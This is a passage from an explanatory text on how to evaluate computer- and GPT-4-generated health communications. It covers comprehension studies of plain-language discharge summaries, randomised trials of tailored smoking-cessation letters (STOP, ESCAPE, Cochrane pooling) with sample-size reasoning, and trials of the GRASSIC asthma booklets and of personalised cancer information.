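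### Asking questions and marking the answers

A comprehension test can be very short. *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used four multiple-choice questions for each discharge summary. The questions covered why the patient came to hospital, what happened there, which medicine was part of the treatment afterwards, and why the patient needed to see a specialist. The researchers also asked readers how well they thought they understood the summary and how confident they felt, and recorded how long they took.

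Each participant read two original summaries and two that GPT-4 had put into plain language. They covered heart failure, pneumonia, stroke and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The results for the two kinds of summary were:

| Measure | Original summaries | GPT-4's versions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 4 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 16 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| Average reading time | 324 seconds | 158 seconds |

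Readers of the original summaries rated their own understanding at nearly 80% of the maximum score, yet answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The two scales are not directly comparable, because readers who rate their understanding at 80% are not predicting that they will get 80% of the answers right. Still, a hospital that had only the ratings would have concluded that its summaries were already fairly clear.

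Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but readers can guess. If each question has four options and one correct answer, someone who has not read the summary would get a quarter of them right on average by guessing. Recognising the right medicine in a list is also easier than remembering it at home a week later.

Bert and colleagues tested comprehension with questions that readers partly answered in their own words. They invented an Italian discharge letter for a patient with a chronic lung disease and had GPT-4 rewrite it. They then gave one version or the other to 341 volunteers recruited through social media, and ran a similar study with 791 medical and nursing students. The volunteers' median score was 2 out of 5 with the original and 4 with GPT-4's version, and the students' was 3 out of 6 with the original and 4 with GPT-4's version. The volunteers also found GPT-4's version easier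 to read and understand, giving it a median rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 1 for the original.

Neither group improved on one question, which asked for the date of the follow-up appointment. Bert and colleagues think both letters stated the date clearly, so there was little left to improve. An Italian readability formula gave the two versions similar scores, 49.9 for the volunteers' original letter and 48.6 for GPT-4's, even though one was much easier to understand.

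The size of the gain is less certain than the sample suggests. About a quarter of the volunteers did not complete the comprehension questions. The gain would have disappeared if all the missing readers of GPT-4's letter had scored 0 and all the missing readers of the original had scored 5. Bert and colleagues call this an extreme case, and it is very unlikely, but smaller differences among the missing readers could still have changed the result. The people who marked the open answers also knew which letter each reader had received, and nobody tested the questions in advance.

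### Patients, volunteers and actors

The ideal person to test on Mrs Hill's letter is Mrs Hill, who is ill, worried and about to go home. But because the letter is written for her alone, it needs its own comprehension questions. In a study of 200 patients with 200 different reports, researchers would have to write and check 200 sets of questions, which may be one reason why studies like the Munich trial rely on ratings.

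Kumar and colleagues avoided this by giving real patients the same eight summaries, none of which were about the readers themselves. They recruited through the online portal where Duke University's hospital patients see their records, and invited extra Black and Hispanic patients. The participants were therefore closer to a hospital's population than students are, and 43% were 65 or older. But as the researchers acknowledge, portal users are likely to be better with health information than other patients, and 71% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

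Of the 1,039 people who enrolled, 553 completed the study, according to 2 Minute Medicine, a service that summarises medical research for clinicians. Those who left were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree. Everyone who finished had read both kinds of summary, so the dropout did not create two unequal groups. But it affects the study's most hopeful finding, that the gains were larger among Black and Hispanic patients and among people who reported less health knowledge. In a preliminary analysis, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than White patients on the original summaries and only 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions.

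These results come only from the people in each group who kept going. The true gain is smaller if others gave up because even the plain version was too hard, but any who gave up over the originals might have gained the most from a plain version. The short test may also explain part of the pattern, since a reader who already answers three of four questions correctly can gain only one point.

Online volunteers are much easier to find. *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study that collected answers from 1,815 people in five days through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. AI-written summaries improved the volunteers' comprehension, lowered their anxiety, and made them more willing to wait for their next appointment instead of calling the doctor the same day. But the volunteers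 were imagining that the scan was theirs. People may be calmer about an imagined shadow on a lung than a real one, and the researchers acknowledge that real patients might have responded differently.

Patient actors come somewhere in between. Medical schools train them to play patients consistently, so that every student faces the same case. Researchers can give several actors the same letter and questions, knowing that each has learned to think of the illness as their own. But actors aren't in pain or short of sleep, and they won't forget a dose because a diagnosis frightened them.

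### A crossover study with 48 actors

The volunteers in the radiology study read each original report before the AI version, so they already knew what the scan had found, and probably what the survey would ask, when they read the AI version. Some of the improvement may be due to this familiarity rather than to the AI's writing.

In a crossover study, every participant reads both versions in random order, so any benefit from practice falls equally on both and cancels out in the comparison. Because each person is compared with themselves, the result doesn't depend on which group the good readers end up in, and the study needs fewer people.

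The method works less well if participants learn more from one version than from the other. For example, half the participants might learn from GPT-4's letter that metformin lowers blood sugar, and then read an original letter that lists metformin with no explanation. They would still answer correctly, which would raise the original letter's score and make the study underestimate the difference between the letters.

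Holderried and colleagues ran a crossover study with 48 patient actors from Tübingen and Erlangen. Each actor read a short description of one of the three invented patients from Eisinger and colleagues' earlier study of the letters' accuracy. The actor then read either the original discharge letter or GPT-4's version on a screen, answered questions in their own words, and repeated the task with the other version.

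Two clinicians compared the answers with the list of things a patient should learn. They marked each item as fully stated, partly stated or missing, without knowing which letter the actor had read. Their kappa was 0.97, far above what reviewers usually reach when they judge the letters themselves. Checking an answer for a particular fact is a much narrower task than judging whether a letter is good, and the researchers had defined in advance what counted as a full answer for every item.

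With the original letters, the actors fully stated 38.5% of the items. With GPT-4's letters, they fully stated 45.7%. The share of items that they missed entirely fell from 34.8% to 24.3%. The gain depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic | Fully stated, original letter | Fully stated, GPT-4's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50.8% | 66.9% |
| Appointments and other follow-up tasks | 39.2% | 49.4% |
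| Preventing complications | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Lifestyle and managing the illness | 39.7% | 42.6% |

The original letters listed medicines in a compact table without explanations, while GPT-4 wrote a sentence about what each medicine was for. That probably explains much of the result in the first row. A similar letter would make Mrs Hill more likely to know that she should take warfarin and when to have her blood test.

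Complications are harder to understand. The actors missed 51% of these items with the original letters and 37% with GPT-4's, but the gain was mostly in partial answers, and full answers were hardly more common. Even with GPT-4's letters, more than half of the actors missed each of six items, three of which were about complications. Items about complications often require a reader to connect a symptom with an action, as when a person with diabetes notices a tremor, realises that their blood sugar may be low, and eats something. Mrs Hill's warning about black stools requires the same kind of connection.

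The actors missed nearly a quarter of the items even though they could scroll back to the letter on the screen. However, open questions can underestimate understanding. An actor asked what to watch out for may think two warning signs are enough and leave out a third that they understood. This affects the comparison between letters less, because the same people answered the same questions about both.

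Practice helped a little. The odds of a better mark were 23% higher on the second letter than on the first, whichever version came second. A fixed order like the one in the radiology study would have added this benefit to the AI's score.

The actors had other advantages over real patients. Some of their data was lost, but of the 38 whose details remain, 24 had a university degree. Holderried and colleagues expect that real patients would understand less of either letter, but would still understand GPT-4's version better. They did not measure whether it prevents mistakes at home, and they do not claim that it does.

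### The five missing items

These percentages leave out the five of the 72 items that GPT-4 had dropped from its letters. About 16 actors read each case, so the five items would have added about 80 answers for each version. If the actors had missed all 80 with GPT-4's letters, they would have fully stated roughly 42.5% of the items instead of 45.7%, and missed roughly 29.6% instead of 24.3%.

If the original letters had done as well on these five items as on the rest, GPT-4's letters would still be ahead, but the gain in fully stated items would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 4. Holderried and colleagues ran the analysis with all 72 items and found the same overall pattern.

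The exclusion would matter more for a letter with larger gaps. One letter to Mrs Hill, for example, mentions her heartbeat, her warfarin and her blood test, but not the aspirin or the black stools. If researchers excluded the two missing facts, she could get three out of three. If they counted all five facts she needs to know at home, the same answers would score three out of five.

Some comprehension tests cannot detect what a text leaves out. *ReLay* (2026) studies plain-language summaries of medical research adapted to each reader. GPT-4o wrote ten multiple-choice questions for each research abstract, with plausible wrong answers, and three people with medical training chose four of the ten. The questions cover both simple recall and deeper understanding, but the researchers required that every question be answerable from the summary alone, so the test cannot include a fact that the summary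 omits. This is fair to readers, who shouldn't lose marks for something they weren't told. To detect omissions in a discharge letter, the questions need to come from the source record or from a list that clinicians draw up before anyone sees the letter.

### Compared with what?

All the comprehension studies described so far started from a text that professionals had written mainly for each other, or an imitation of one, so it is not surprising that patients did better with a plain version. A hospital cannot tell from these results whether a person writing for patients would have done just as well.

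*No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) used a stronger comparator, the plain-language summaries that people write for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. At a hospital in Split, Croatia, 133 patients with breast cancer read either these summaries or ChatGPT's, without knowing which. The summaries covered exercise during treatment and psychological support. The primary outcome was how strongly patients intended to follow the advice, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured comprehension, trust and clarity.

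There was no significant overall difference on any of these measures, but the study may have been too small to detect one. An analysis that the researchers planned after seeing the data supported the conclusion that the two kinds of summary were equivalent for intention, comprehension, trust and clarity. The one clear advantage for ChatGPT was that patients felt more confident in their decisions after reading its summary on psychological support, though this does not show that their decisions were right.

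The study used general summaries that were the same for every reader, so it does not show whether the result holds for individual letters. It does suggest that much of the benefit in the other studies comes from plain language rather than from anything specific to a model's writing. For Mrs Hill, the more realistic alternative to a machine-written letter may be a technical letter, because few hospitals have staff with time to write a plain one to each patient by hand.

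## Randomised trials of smoking letters

The standard way to find out whether a letter about giving up smoking leads more people to stop is a randomised trial. Testing comprehension would tell researchers little, because most smokers already know that cigarettes harm them, and a smoker can understand the letter and still go on smoking.

### How a trial tests a letter

Researchers recruit smokers, randomly decide who receives which text, and later measure the outcome in the same way for everyone. They assign the texts randomly because smokers differ in ways that affect the result. If a clinic sent personal letters to patients who asked for one, those patients would probably stop smoking more often than the rest even if the letters were useless, because people who ask for help have often half decided to stop already. Random assignment spreads determined and reluctant smokers roughly evenly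 across the groups, along with differences that nobody thought to measure. Because the groups still won't match exactly, researchers also calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they found.

A crossover design like the one with the patient actors does not work for smoking, because a person who has stopped after one letter cannot start again to test the other. Each participant provides evidence about only one letter, so a trial needs many more people.

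The result also depends on what the comparison group receives. If 5% of people who receive a tailored letter stop smoking, that figure means little on its own, because some smokers stop every year without a letter. Comparing the tailored group with people who receive nothing shows whether sending a letter helps. To learn whether tailoring adds anything, which a health service needs to know before it pays for questionnaires and software, researchers have to give the comparison group a good standard letter.

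### The STOP trial

The STOP trial in Aberdeen included both comparators. Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) report the medical results in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues discuss the trial's lessons for evaluating generated text in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*.

The team took the names of 7,427 patients from the records of six general practices and posted each of them the four-page questionnaire. In the end 2,553 smokers took part. A computer assigned them to groups only after they had returned the questionnaire, so all of them had answered the same questions about their smoking:

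- 857 people received a letter that STOP wrote from their answers.
- 846 people received a standard letter.
- 850 people received only a note thanking them for taking part.

The researchers made the standard letter by running STOP on a blank questionnaire and tidying the result by hand, so both letters drew on the same stock of text. If they had compared the tailored letter with something weaker, such as a thin leaflet, any advantage might have come from better writing rather than from tailoring.

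To write the tailored letters, the program sorted smokers into seven categories by how soon they intended to stop and the balance of their reasons for and against smoking. The category determined the letter's main topics, and the person's other answers determined the details. One woman, whom the researchers call Heather Stewart, had smoked for 20 years and smoked 11 to 15 cigarettes a day. She did not intend to stop in the next six months, but she ticked more dislikes about smoking than likes. STOP's rules treated her as someone who lacked confidence. Her letter showed her likes and dislikes on a pair of scales, reminded her that she had once stopped for more than a month, and discussed her worries about stress and weight.

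It did not include any specific technique for stopping. The standard letter had several, such as delaying the first cigarette of the day by half an hour, picking a day to stop, and getting rid of all ashtrays the day before.

Six months later the team asked everyone whether they had smoked in the last seven days, "even a puff", and 154 people said they had not. A nurse then asked these people for a saliva sample, which a laboratory tested for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. By that time 33 of them had started smoking again, seven refused, and the nurse could not reach or meet another 15. The test confirmed the claims of 89 of the 99 who gave a sample. The researchers counted everyone else as a smoker, including the 558 people who never answered the follow-up questions.

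The trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or £30 per participant. Most of the money went on staff, who sent more than 10,000 mailings and processed the replies.

### What happened to the smokers

The last two columns of the table cover only people who answered the follow-up questionnaire. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far the true rate could be from the observed one.

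| Group | Confirmed as having stopped | Share of the group | Remembered a letter about stopping | Kept the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored letter | 30 of 857 | 3.5% (2.3% to 4.7%) | 64% | 29% |
| Standard letter | 37 of 846 | 4.4% (3.0% to 5.8%) | 46% | 19% |
| No letter | 22 of 850 | 2.6% (1.5% to 3.7%) | 21% | – |

The tailored letters did slightly worse than the standard one. The gap could easily be due to chance, because two equally good letters would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. The tailored group also happened to contain more heavy smokers, who find it harder to stop, but the standard letter was still slightly ahead after the researchers adjusted for this.

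Even the standard letter's advantage over no letter is uncertain. A simple comparison gives a P value of 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 4.7% of the time. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the P value rises to 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

If the trial had compared the tailored letter only with no letter, the researchers would have seen that people who got it were 39% more likely to stop smoking (P = 0.25). They might have thought this a promising result that needed a larger trial, and would not have learned that a standard, untailored letter did at least as well.

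Other measures favoured the tailored letters. People were more likely to remember them, keep them and write comments about them (20% against 12%), although they did not rate them as more useful or relevant. One smoker carried the letter around and looked at it when tempted. Another found it patronising: "Smoking obviously impairs my physical health — not my intelligence!" A researcher who had used only these measures would probably have called the tailored letter a success. The measures also depend on people's memories, and a fifth of the no-letter group said they remembered receiving a letter.

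Among heavy smokers who had not stopped, those sent a tailored letter were 76% more likely than those sent no letter to have moved closer to trying. But Lennox and colleagues examined several subgroups and more than one outcome, so this result could be due to chance, and they want another study to confirm it. Meanwhile, they recommend posting the standard letter, at an estimated cost of £37 to £89 for each additional person who stops. Reiter and colleagues report that STOP never went into routine use.

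### How many smokers a trial needs

Before a trial starts, researchers choose the smallest difference that they want to be able to detect and calculate how many people they need. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power), and no more than a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. For two groups with success rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, a common approximation is:

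people per group = 7.84 × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.84 to the 80% power. The part in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The last part has the largest effect in practice, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

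The Aberdeen team expected about 8% of the no-letter group to stop, as in earlier trials, and considered an increase to 13% worthwhile. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.1131) / 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or about 585 per group, close to the 590 they planned. They recruited around 850 per group, which seemed more than enough. But only 2.6% of the no-letter group stopped, and the groups differed by one or two percentage points instead of five.

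To distinguish 3.5% from 4.4%, the calculation is:

7.84 × (0.0338 + 0.0421) / 0.009<sup>2</sup> ≈ 7,300 people per group

With 850 people per group, the chance of detecting such a difference was only about 16%. Two groups of 7,300 would cost about £440,000 at £30 per person. If people agreed to take part at the same rate as in Aberdeen, the researchers would have to approach more than 42,000 smokers.

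The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two STOP letters runs from 2.7 percentage points in favour of the standard letter to 1.0 in favour of the tailored one. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from STOP's tailoring, including the five points that the team had hoped to gain from its letters. A gain of half a point remains possible. Most trials could not detect a difference that small, but it could matter, because it would be 5,000 people if the letter were sent to a million smokers.

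These trials have so many participants because few people stop smoking and the only result for each person is whether they stopped. Reiter and colleagues contrast STOP with earlier tests of generated text that had 10, 26 and 30 participants. One of these counted the mistakes people made while following written instructions. Everyone in such a test gives a detailed score, whereas 97% of the people in the STOP trial gave the same answer, "still smoking".

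### Four explanations for the result

The trial did not reveal why the tailored letters failed to do better. Reiter and colleagues consider four possible explanations:

- Tailoring cannot have much effect, because what matters is that a smoker's doctor has written at all.
- Tailoring could work, but only with much more knowledge about the smoker than a multiple-choice questionnaire provides.
- Tailoring from a questionnaire can work, but the team did it badly.
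- The letters helped some people, such as heavy or discouraged smokers, but the trial was too small to show it.

A brief talk with a doctor about smoking helps about 2% of people to stop, and the standard letter raised the quit rate by 1.8 percentage points. If 2% is about the most that a short message from a doctor can achieve, tailoring could have added almost nothing to the standard letter's effect.

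Smokers' comments in a small pilot study suggest that the questionnaire missed a lot. A single mother said the stress of her child's tantrums had made her last attempt to quit fail, and no box on the form covered that. Doctors also noticed things that the program could not use. *Knowledge Acquisition for Natural Language Generation*, by Reiter, Robertson and Osman, describes a doctor who recognised a smoker's address while writing a sample letter. The doctor guessed that the smoker lived several floors up and worried that growing breathlessness would confine him to his home. The researchers thought this reasoning needed too much general knowledge for a computer. A current language model could plausibly make the same guess from an address and a medical record, so their view is worth testing again.

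The strongest evidence that the team got the tailoring wrong concerns practical advice, which may have been the most useful part of the letter. STOP's rules came from a theory that people pass through stages on the way to stopping, and they produced tailored letters of which only about a third explained how to stop, while every standard letter did. The most common complaint about the content of the tailored letters was that they had too little of this advice.

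The idea that the letters helped particular groups has the weakest support. Among people who wanted to stop but did not intend to try, the quit rate was 60% higher with a tailored letter than with a standard one. But so few of them stopped with either letter that the difference could be due to chance.

All four explanations predict that about as many people would stop smoking with one letter as with the other, as happened in the trial. The two letters differed in topics, personal details and practical advice, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Researchers would need another group whose tailored letters included the missing advice to test whether its absence was the problem, and a group whose letters drew on a long interview to test whether more knowledge was needed. If each change raised the quit rate from 4.4% to 5.4%, each comparison would again need about 7,300 people per group.

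The developers of STOP needed an explanation to decide what to do next, but a health service can decide whether to buy the system without one.

### Asking smokers which letter they prefer

The Aberdeen team also ran smaller, much cheaper studies. In one, two experts revised the same computer-written letter. One used short, simple sentences to make it as easy to read as possible. The other used more complex sentences, thinking they could sound friendlier and more understanding. The researchers showed both versions to 20 smokers. Eight preferred the easy version, nine preferred the friendly one, and three thought they were the same.

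Reiter and colleagues took this as a sign that varying the style between smokers may be useful. That is possible, but people choosing at random would also split about evenly. With only 17 votes, the true share of smokers who prefer the easy version could be anywhere from about 23% to 72%. The researchers could have tested their idea by showing each person several pairs of letters to see whether each person kept choosing the same style.

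Preferences are also a poor guide to behaviour. Some smokers told the team that a more "brutal" approach would work better on them, but a person who asks for a frightening letter may still throw it away.

Small studies are more useful for suggesting what to change. Another comparison of letters suggested that older people preferred a more formal style. The team found from the questionnaires that many people whom STOP classified as committed smokers smoked only a little, probably for social reasons. A letter could have urged them to stop before they became addicted. The analysis also suggested that the program should have taken more account of how addicted each smoker was. But by the time the researchers had enough questionnaires to discover this, the trial had started and they could no longer change the letters.

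Researchers can first use cheap comparisons to remove obvious faults, then run a trial on the improved letter. A vote among 20 smokers about the amount of practical advice might have exposed STOP's most likely fault before the team spent £75,000. Reiter and colleagues regard the small studies as a supplement to the trial, not a replacement. They add that the trial made the program more robust, because the program had to cope with inconsistent or badly scanned questionnaires from thousands of real people.

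### An earlier success

Reiter and colleagues in Aberdeen had good reason to expect a better result. They took their inspiration from letters by Victor Strecher's group in the United States and hoped to improve on them with better language generation. *The Effects of Computer-Tailored Smoking Cessation Messages in Family Practice Settings* (Strecher, Kreuter and colleagues, 1994) describes two randomised trials with patients of family doctors in North Carolina.

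In one trial, 72 smokers received either a tailored letter or a generic one of similar length and appearance. Four months later, 20.8% of those with a tailored letter reported that they had stopped, against 7.4% of those with the generic letter. In the other, 296 smokers who wanted to stop within six months received either a tailored letter or nothing. In both trials the difference was statistically significant only among people who smoked fewer than 20 cigarettes a day:

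| Trial | Comparator | People who answered the follow-up | Lighter smokers who reported stopping, tailored letter | Lighter smokers who reported stopping, comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-month trial | Generic letter | 51 | 30.7% | 7.1% |
| Six-month trial | No letter | 197 | 19.1% | 7.3% |

Strecher and colleagues had predicted that lighter smokers would benefit most, because letters cannot treat a physical dependence on nicotine. The subgroup result is therefore more credible than one they had noticed afterwards. But the numbers are tiny. In the four-month trial, the overall rates correspond to five people out of 24 and two out of 27. Among the lighter smokers, they correspond to about four people against one, so the result could have disappeared if two people had behaved differently.

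The quit rates were also high because the researchers relied on what people told them, with no laboratory test, and left out people who did not answer the follow-up. When they counted those people as smokers, the differences remained, but the rates fell to 25.0% against 5.3% in the four-month trial and 13.2% against 4.8% in the other.

In the STOP trial, such choices make a large difference to the success rate. Across all three groups, 3.5% of participants had a confirmed claim to have stopped smoking. Accepting every claim would have raised the rate to 6.0%, and also leaving out people who did not reply would have raised it to 7.7%. Lennox and colleagues estimate that their rate would have been 20% or more if they had used all the methods of the earlier studies, one of which based its success rate on lighter smokers who intended to stop.

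These choices inflate the quit rates in every group, so they do not automatically create a difference between letters. They could create one if people who receive a personal letter feel more obliged to claim they have quit. In the STOP trial, lighter smokers did no better with the tailored letter (25 of 563 stopped) than with the standard one (31 of 597), while 16 of 582 stopped with no letter.

### ESCAPE

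Gilbert, Leurent and colleagues (2013), in *ESCAPE*, ran a much larger trial in 123 general practices across the UK. They posted questionnaires to 58,660 smokers, enrolled 6,911 and analysed the results of 6,697. Half of the participants, the control group, received standard information about stopping. The other half received the same information plus two computer-tailored texts, an advice report and a later progress report. The program also adapted these texts to the person's reading ability.

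The primary outcome was whether people reported, six months after joining, that they had not smoked for at least three months. In the tailored group, 3.2% reported this, compared with 2.7% of the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time, so the trial does not show that the reports helped people to stop for good. More people in the tailored group tried to stop (32.3% against 29.6%), a statistically significant difference.

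By the formula above, a trial would need about 18,000 people per group to distinguish 3.2% from 2.7%. ESCAPE was more than twice the size of STOP but had less than a fifth of that number per group.

The tailored group received everything that the control group did, plus two extra mailings, so its additional attempts to stop smoking may have come from the tailoring or from more frequent reminders. A third group that received two extra standard mailings would have helped to separate these effects.

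The trial's published plan, *Effectiveness of computer-tailored Smoking Cessation Advice in Primary Care (ESCAPE)*, argues that such a modest intervention could have a large effect on public health even with a small success rate, if it is cheap and reaches many smokers. But only 11.8% of the smokers who received a questionnaire joined the trial. A practice can post a standard letter to every smoker on its list, but it can send a tailored letter only to those who provide information about themselves. To get the same number of people to stop smoking, the tailored letter would have to work much better on the few who reply.

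### Tailoring or extra contact

When single trials are too small, researchers can combine them. Cochrane's *Do printed self-help materials help people to quit smoking?* covers 75 trials found up to March 2018 and groups them by what the materials were compared with. It reports a risk ratio for each comparison. This is the share of people who stopped smoking in one group divided by the share in the other. A ratio of 1.34 means people in the first group were 34% more likely to stop, and a confidence interval that includes 1 means there may be no difference.

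| Comparison | Trials | People | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard materials against nothing | 11 | 13,241 | 1.19 (1.03 to 1.37) |
| Tailored materials against nothing | 10 | 14,359 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Tailored materials against standard ones, with more mailings for the tailored group | 9 | 14,166 | 1.42 (1.20 to 1.68) |
| Tailored materials against standard ones, with equal contact | 10 | 11,024 | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.30) |

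Tailored materials look clearly effective in the two comparisons where the tailored group also heard from the researchers more often. When contact was equal, the advantage almost disappeared. The simplest explanation is that much of the apparent benefit came from the extra mailings.

A small benefit is still possible. If 44 of every 1,000 people stop smoking after a standard letter, as in Aberdeen, the last row of the table is compatible with 39 to 57 stopping after a tailored one. The results of the ten trials in that row also vary more than chance would explain, so some systems may tailor better than others. Repeated contact is arguably part of tailoring, because a program can send a progress report only if it has asked about progress. In that case, the fair comparison is with several standard letters, which would be cheaper.

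Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate and judges 30 of the 75 trials to be at high risk of bias.

*Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* describes an older pooled analysis of 32 studies, in which 20% of people stopped smoking with computer-tailored help and 14% without it. The comparison groups received either an untailored text or only an assessment, so the 6-point gap combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of getting any help at all. The researchers relied on self-reports of quitting.

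Single trials can have the same fault. Meyer, Ulbricht and colleagues (2008), in *Proactive interventions for smoking cessation in general medical practice*, tested tailored letters on 1,499 German patients against brief advice from a doctor and against an assessment alone. The trial had no standard letter, so they could not measure the effect of tailoring. In another trial, *Effectiveness of personalised risk information and taster sessions*, people who received a tailored letter and an invitation to an introductory session had more than double the odds of attending a stop-smoking service of people who received a generic letter, but the sessions may explain most of that difference.

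### Why such trials are rare

When the Aberdeen team published its results, it knew of no earlier study that had rigorously compared how computer-written texts and an alternative, such as a fixed letter, affected readers. Twenty-five years later, Reiter still describes randomised trials as very rare in research on language processing, and finds very little work of any kind on how systems change real-world outcomes.

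*SPHERE* (2025) found a similar gap in a review of 30 papers on systems in which people work with AI. Only 10 of the 18 papers from language processing tested how well the system helped people with a task, compared with 20 of the 21 papers from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Some papers belonged to both fields. Only two papers studied users after the system had gone into real use.

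Cost is an obvious reason to avoid trials, which also take far longer than automatic scoring. The delay matters more with language models, because developers may replace a model several times before a trial of its letters ends. Reiter also blames pressure to publish many papers, which encourages quick evaluations.

Another reason, according to the Aberdeen team, is that computing researchers seldom publish failures. In medicine, a negative trial is useful because others can combine it with the positive ones. If only successful trials of smoking letters had been published, a pooled analysis would have made tailoring look more effective than it is.

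Randomised trials of generated text have begun to appear in medicine, and Reiter notes that their results sometimes differ from those of the usual evaluations in computing. Some health outcomes are easier to study than smoking. Hospitals already record admissions, the outcome that improved in the GRASSIC asthma trial, so researchers can count them without asking thousands of people for a saliva sample.

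## Randomised trials with other outcomes: asthma, cancer and hospital discharge

The smoking trials needed thousands of people because so few smokers stop. People with severe asthma go into hospital much more often than smokers quit, so a trial can detect a change in admissions with fewer patients. A questionnaire about anxiety or confidence gives a score for every patient, so a trial that uses one may need only a hundred or so. But a score is a less direct measure of what matters to Mrs Hill, which is staying well at home.

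### Asthma booklets and hospital admissions

Osman, Abdalla and colleagues (1994), in *Reducing hospital admission through computer supported education for asthma patients*, report the trial of the GRASSIC booklets. They recruited 801 adults from outpatient clinics in north-east Scotland and followed each for a year. Everyone saw a doctor every three months and received the usual spoken advice. A randomly chosen 397 also received four booklets, the first at the clinic and the others by post at monthly intervals.

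A mail-merge program filled in each booklet from the health board's patient database. It named the patient's medicines and could add a passage against smoking for smokers only. A questionnaire with each booklet asked patients to rate every section and invited further questions, which the team answered in a later booklet or passed to the patient's consultant.

Across all 801 patients, the two groups did not differ significantly on any outcome, including hospital admissions. GRASSIC is known for its result in 89 patients whose asthma was too severe for them to join the part of the study that compared two ways of organising care. Among these patients, those with booklets averaged 0.40 admissions over the year, compared with 0.74 for those without. The booklet group's average was 54% of the other group's, with a confidence interval from 30% to 97%. The paper's abstract reports this as "54% fewer"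 admissions, but the reduction is 46%.

The researchers randomised these 89 patients separately, so the comparison is fair, but it is small. If about half received booklets, the averages correspond to roughly 18 admissions against 33. One patient with repeated attacks can account for several admissions, and the confidence interval almost reaches 100%, which would mean no difference.

Staff illness also delayed the booklets until June 1990, when the first patients, who had joined in October 1989, had only about four months left in the study. Osman and colleagues therefore estimated that a full year with the booklets would have resulted in 0.09 admissions against 0.19 for all the patients, a reduction of about half. The adjustment is reasonable, because a booklet cannot prevent an admission that happens before it arrives. But the estimate comes from a statistical model and could be wrong if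 patients who joined late differed from those who joined early.

The other outcomes were mixed. With the same adjustment, patients whose sleep varied had 20% fewer disturbed nights if they received booklets. Prescriptions and courses of steroid tablets did not change. Among patients who already owned a peak flow meter, which measures how fast a person can breathe out, those with booklets saw their family doctor about troublesome asthma 58% more often. Their asthma may have been worse, or they may have learned to ask for help early. Admissions are easier to interpret because few people would consider an increase a good result.

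It is also unclear how much the personal details contributed. Reiter and Osman later wrote that the control patients received non-personalised material, but the 1994 paper describes only spoken advice. If the paper is right, the trial compared patients who got personalised booklets and extra contact with patients who got no booklets. Personalised smoking letters also looked effective when compared with no letters, but lost most of their advantage when the other group received standard letters equally often. GRASSIC's patients most valued information on what to do in a serious attack (73%), good breathing (68%) and their own relief medicine (67%). Only the last depended on the patient's record, so a good standard booklet might have prevented many of the same admissions.

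### Why GRASSIC never went into service

Reiter and Osman estimate that GRASSIC saved the health service about £500 a year for each patient with severe asthma, and could have saved about £5 million a year across Scotland. However, the team did not deploy GRASSIC. Instead, they used what they had learned from the trial about patients' needs to rewrite the standard booklets, and added a page where a doctor or nurse could write a personal plan by hand in a few minutes.

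Part of the reason was that the developers were researchers, without the means to turn a prototype into reliable software with manuals and support, and no existing team was responsible for this kind of program. Clinics also used different record systems, and the one at GRASSIC's clinic was more advanced than most. The developers doubted that doctors would bother to learn the program, because asthma was only a small part of their work. The savings would go to the health service, and an individual doctor would hardly notice slightly fewer patients going into hospital.

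How quickly GRASSIC would pay for itself also depended on the alternative. Compared with the old standard booklets, it would probably have taken less than a year. Compared with the rewritten booklets and their handwritten page, it might have taken more than three years, when the usual limit for such software was two to three. The longer estimate rests on an untested guess that the handwritten version kept most of the benefit.

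A later trial makes the guess more plausible. *Interventions to Improve Communication at Hospital Discharge and Rates of Readmission*, a review, describes a 2002 study by another team under Osman of 280 patients in hospital with acute asthma. Half of them saw a specialist nurse twice during their stay and took home a booklet and a written plan. Within a year, 17% of this group were back in hospital, against 27% of those who had usual care. Only one patient in the nurse's group and four in the other had returned within 30 days, too few to show a difference, so a one-month follow-up would have missed the benefit.

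### Computer information for cancer patients

A trial with many outcomes can favour a different text on each. Jones, Pearson and colleagues (1999), in *Randomised trial of personalised computer based information for cancer patients*, recruited 525 people who were starting radiotherapy at a cancer centre in Glasgow, and randomly assigned them to three kinds of information:

- 178 people could use a touch-screen computer that showed a summary of their own medical record. They could select a term such as "grade II" to read what it meant.
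- 167 people could use a similar computer that held only general information about cancer.
- 180 people could take as many printed booklets as they liked from a folder.

The people in both computer groups also received printouts of the pages they had viewed. Here are some of the results.

| Result | Personal information on computer | General information on computer | Booklets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned something new | 62% | 50% | 49% |
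| Found the information relevant | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Felt overwhelmed | 21% | 29% | 44% |
| Found the information too limited | 49% | 56% | 32% |
| Used the printed material at home | 70% | 57% | 83% |
| Showed the material to family or friends | 36% | 22% | 21% |
| Anxious or borderline anxious at the start | 38% | 37% | 32% |
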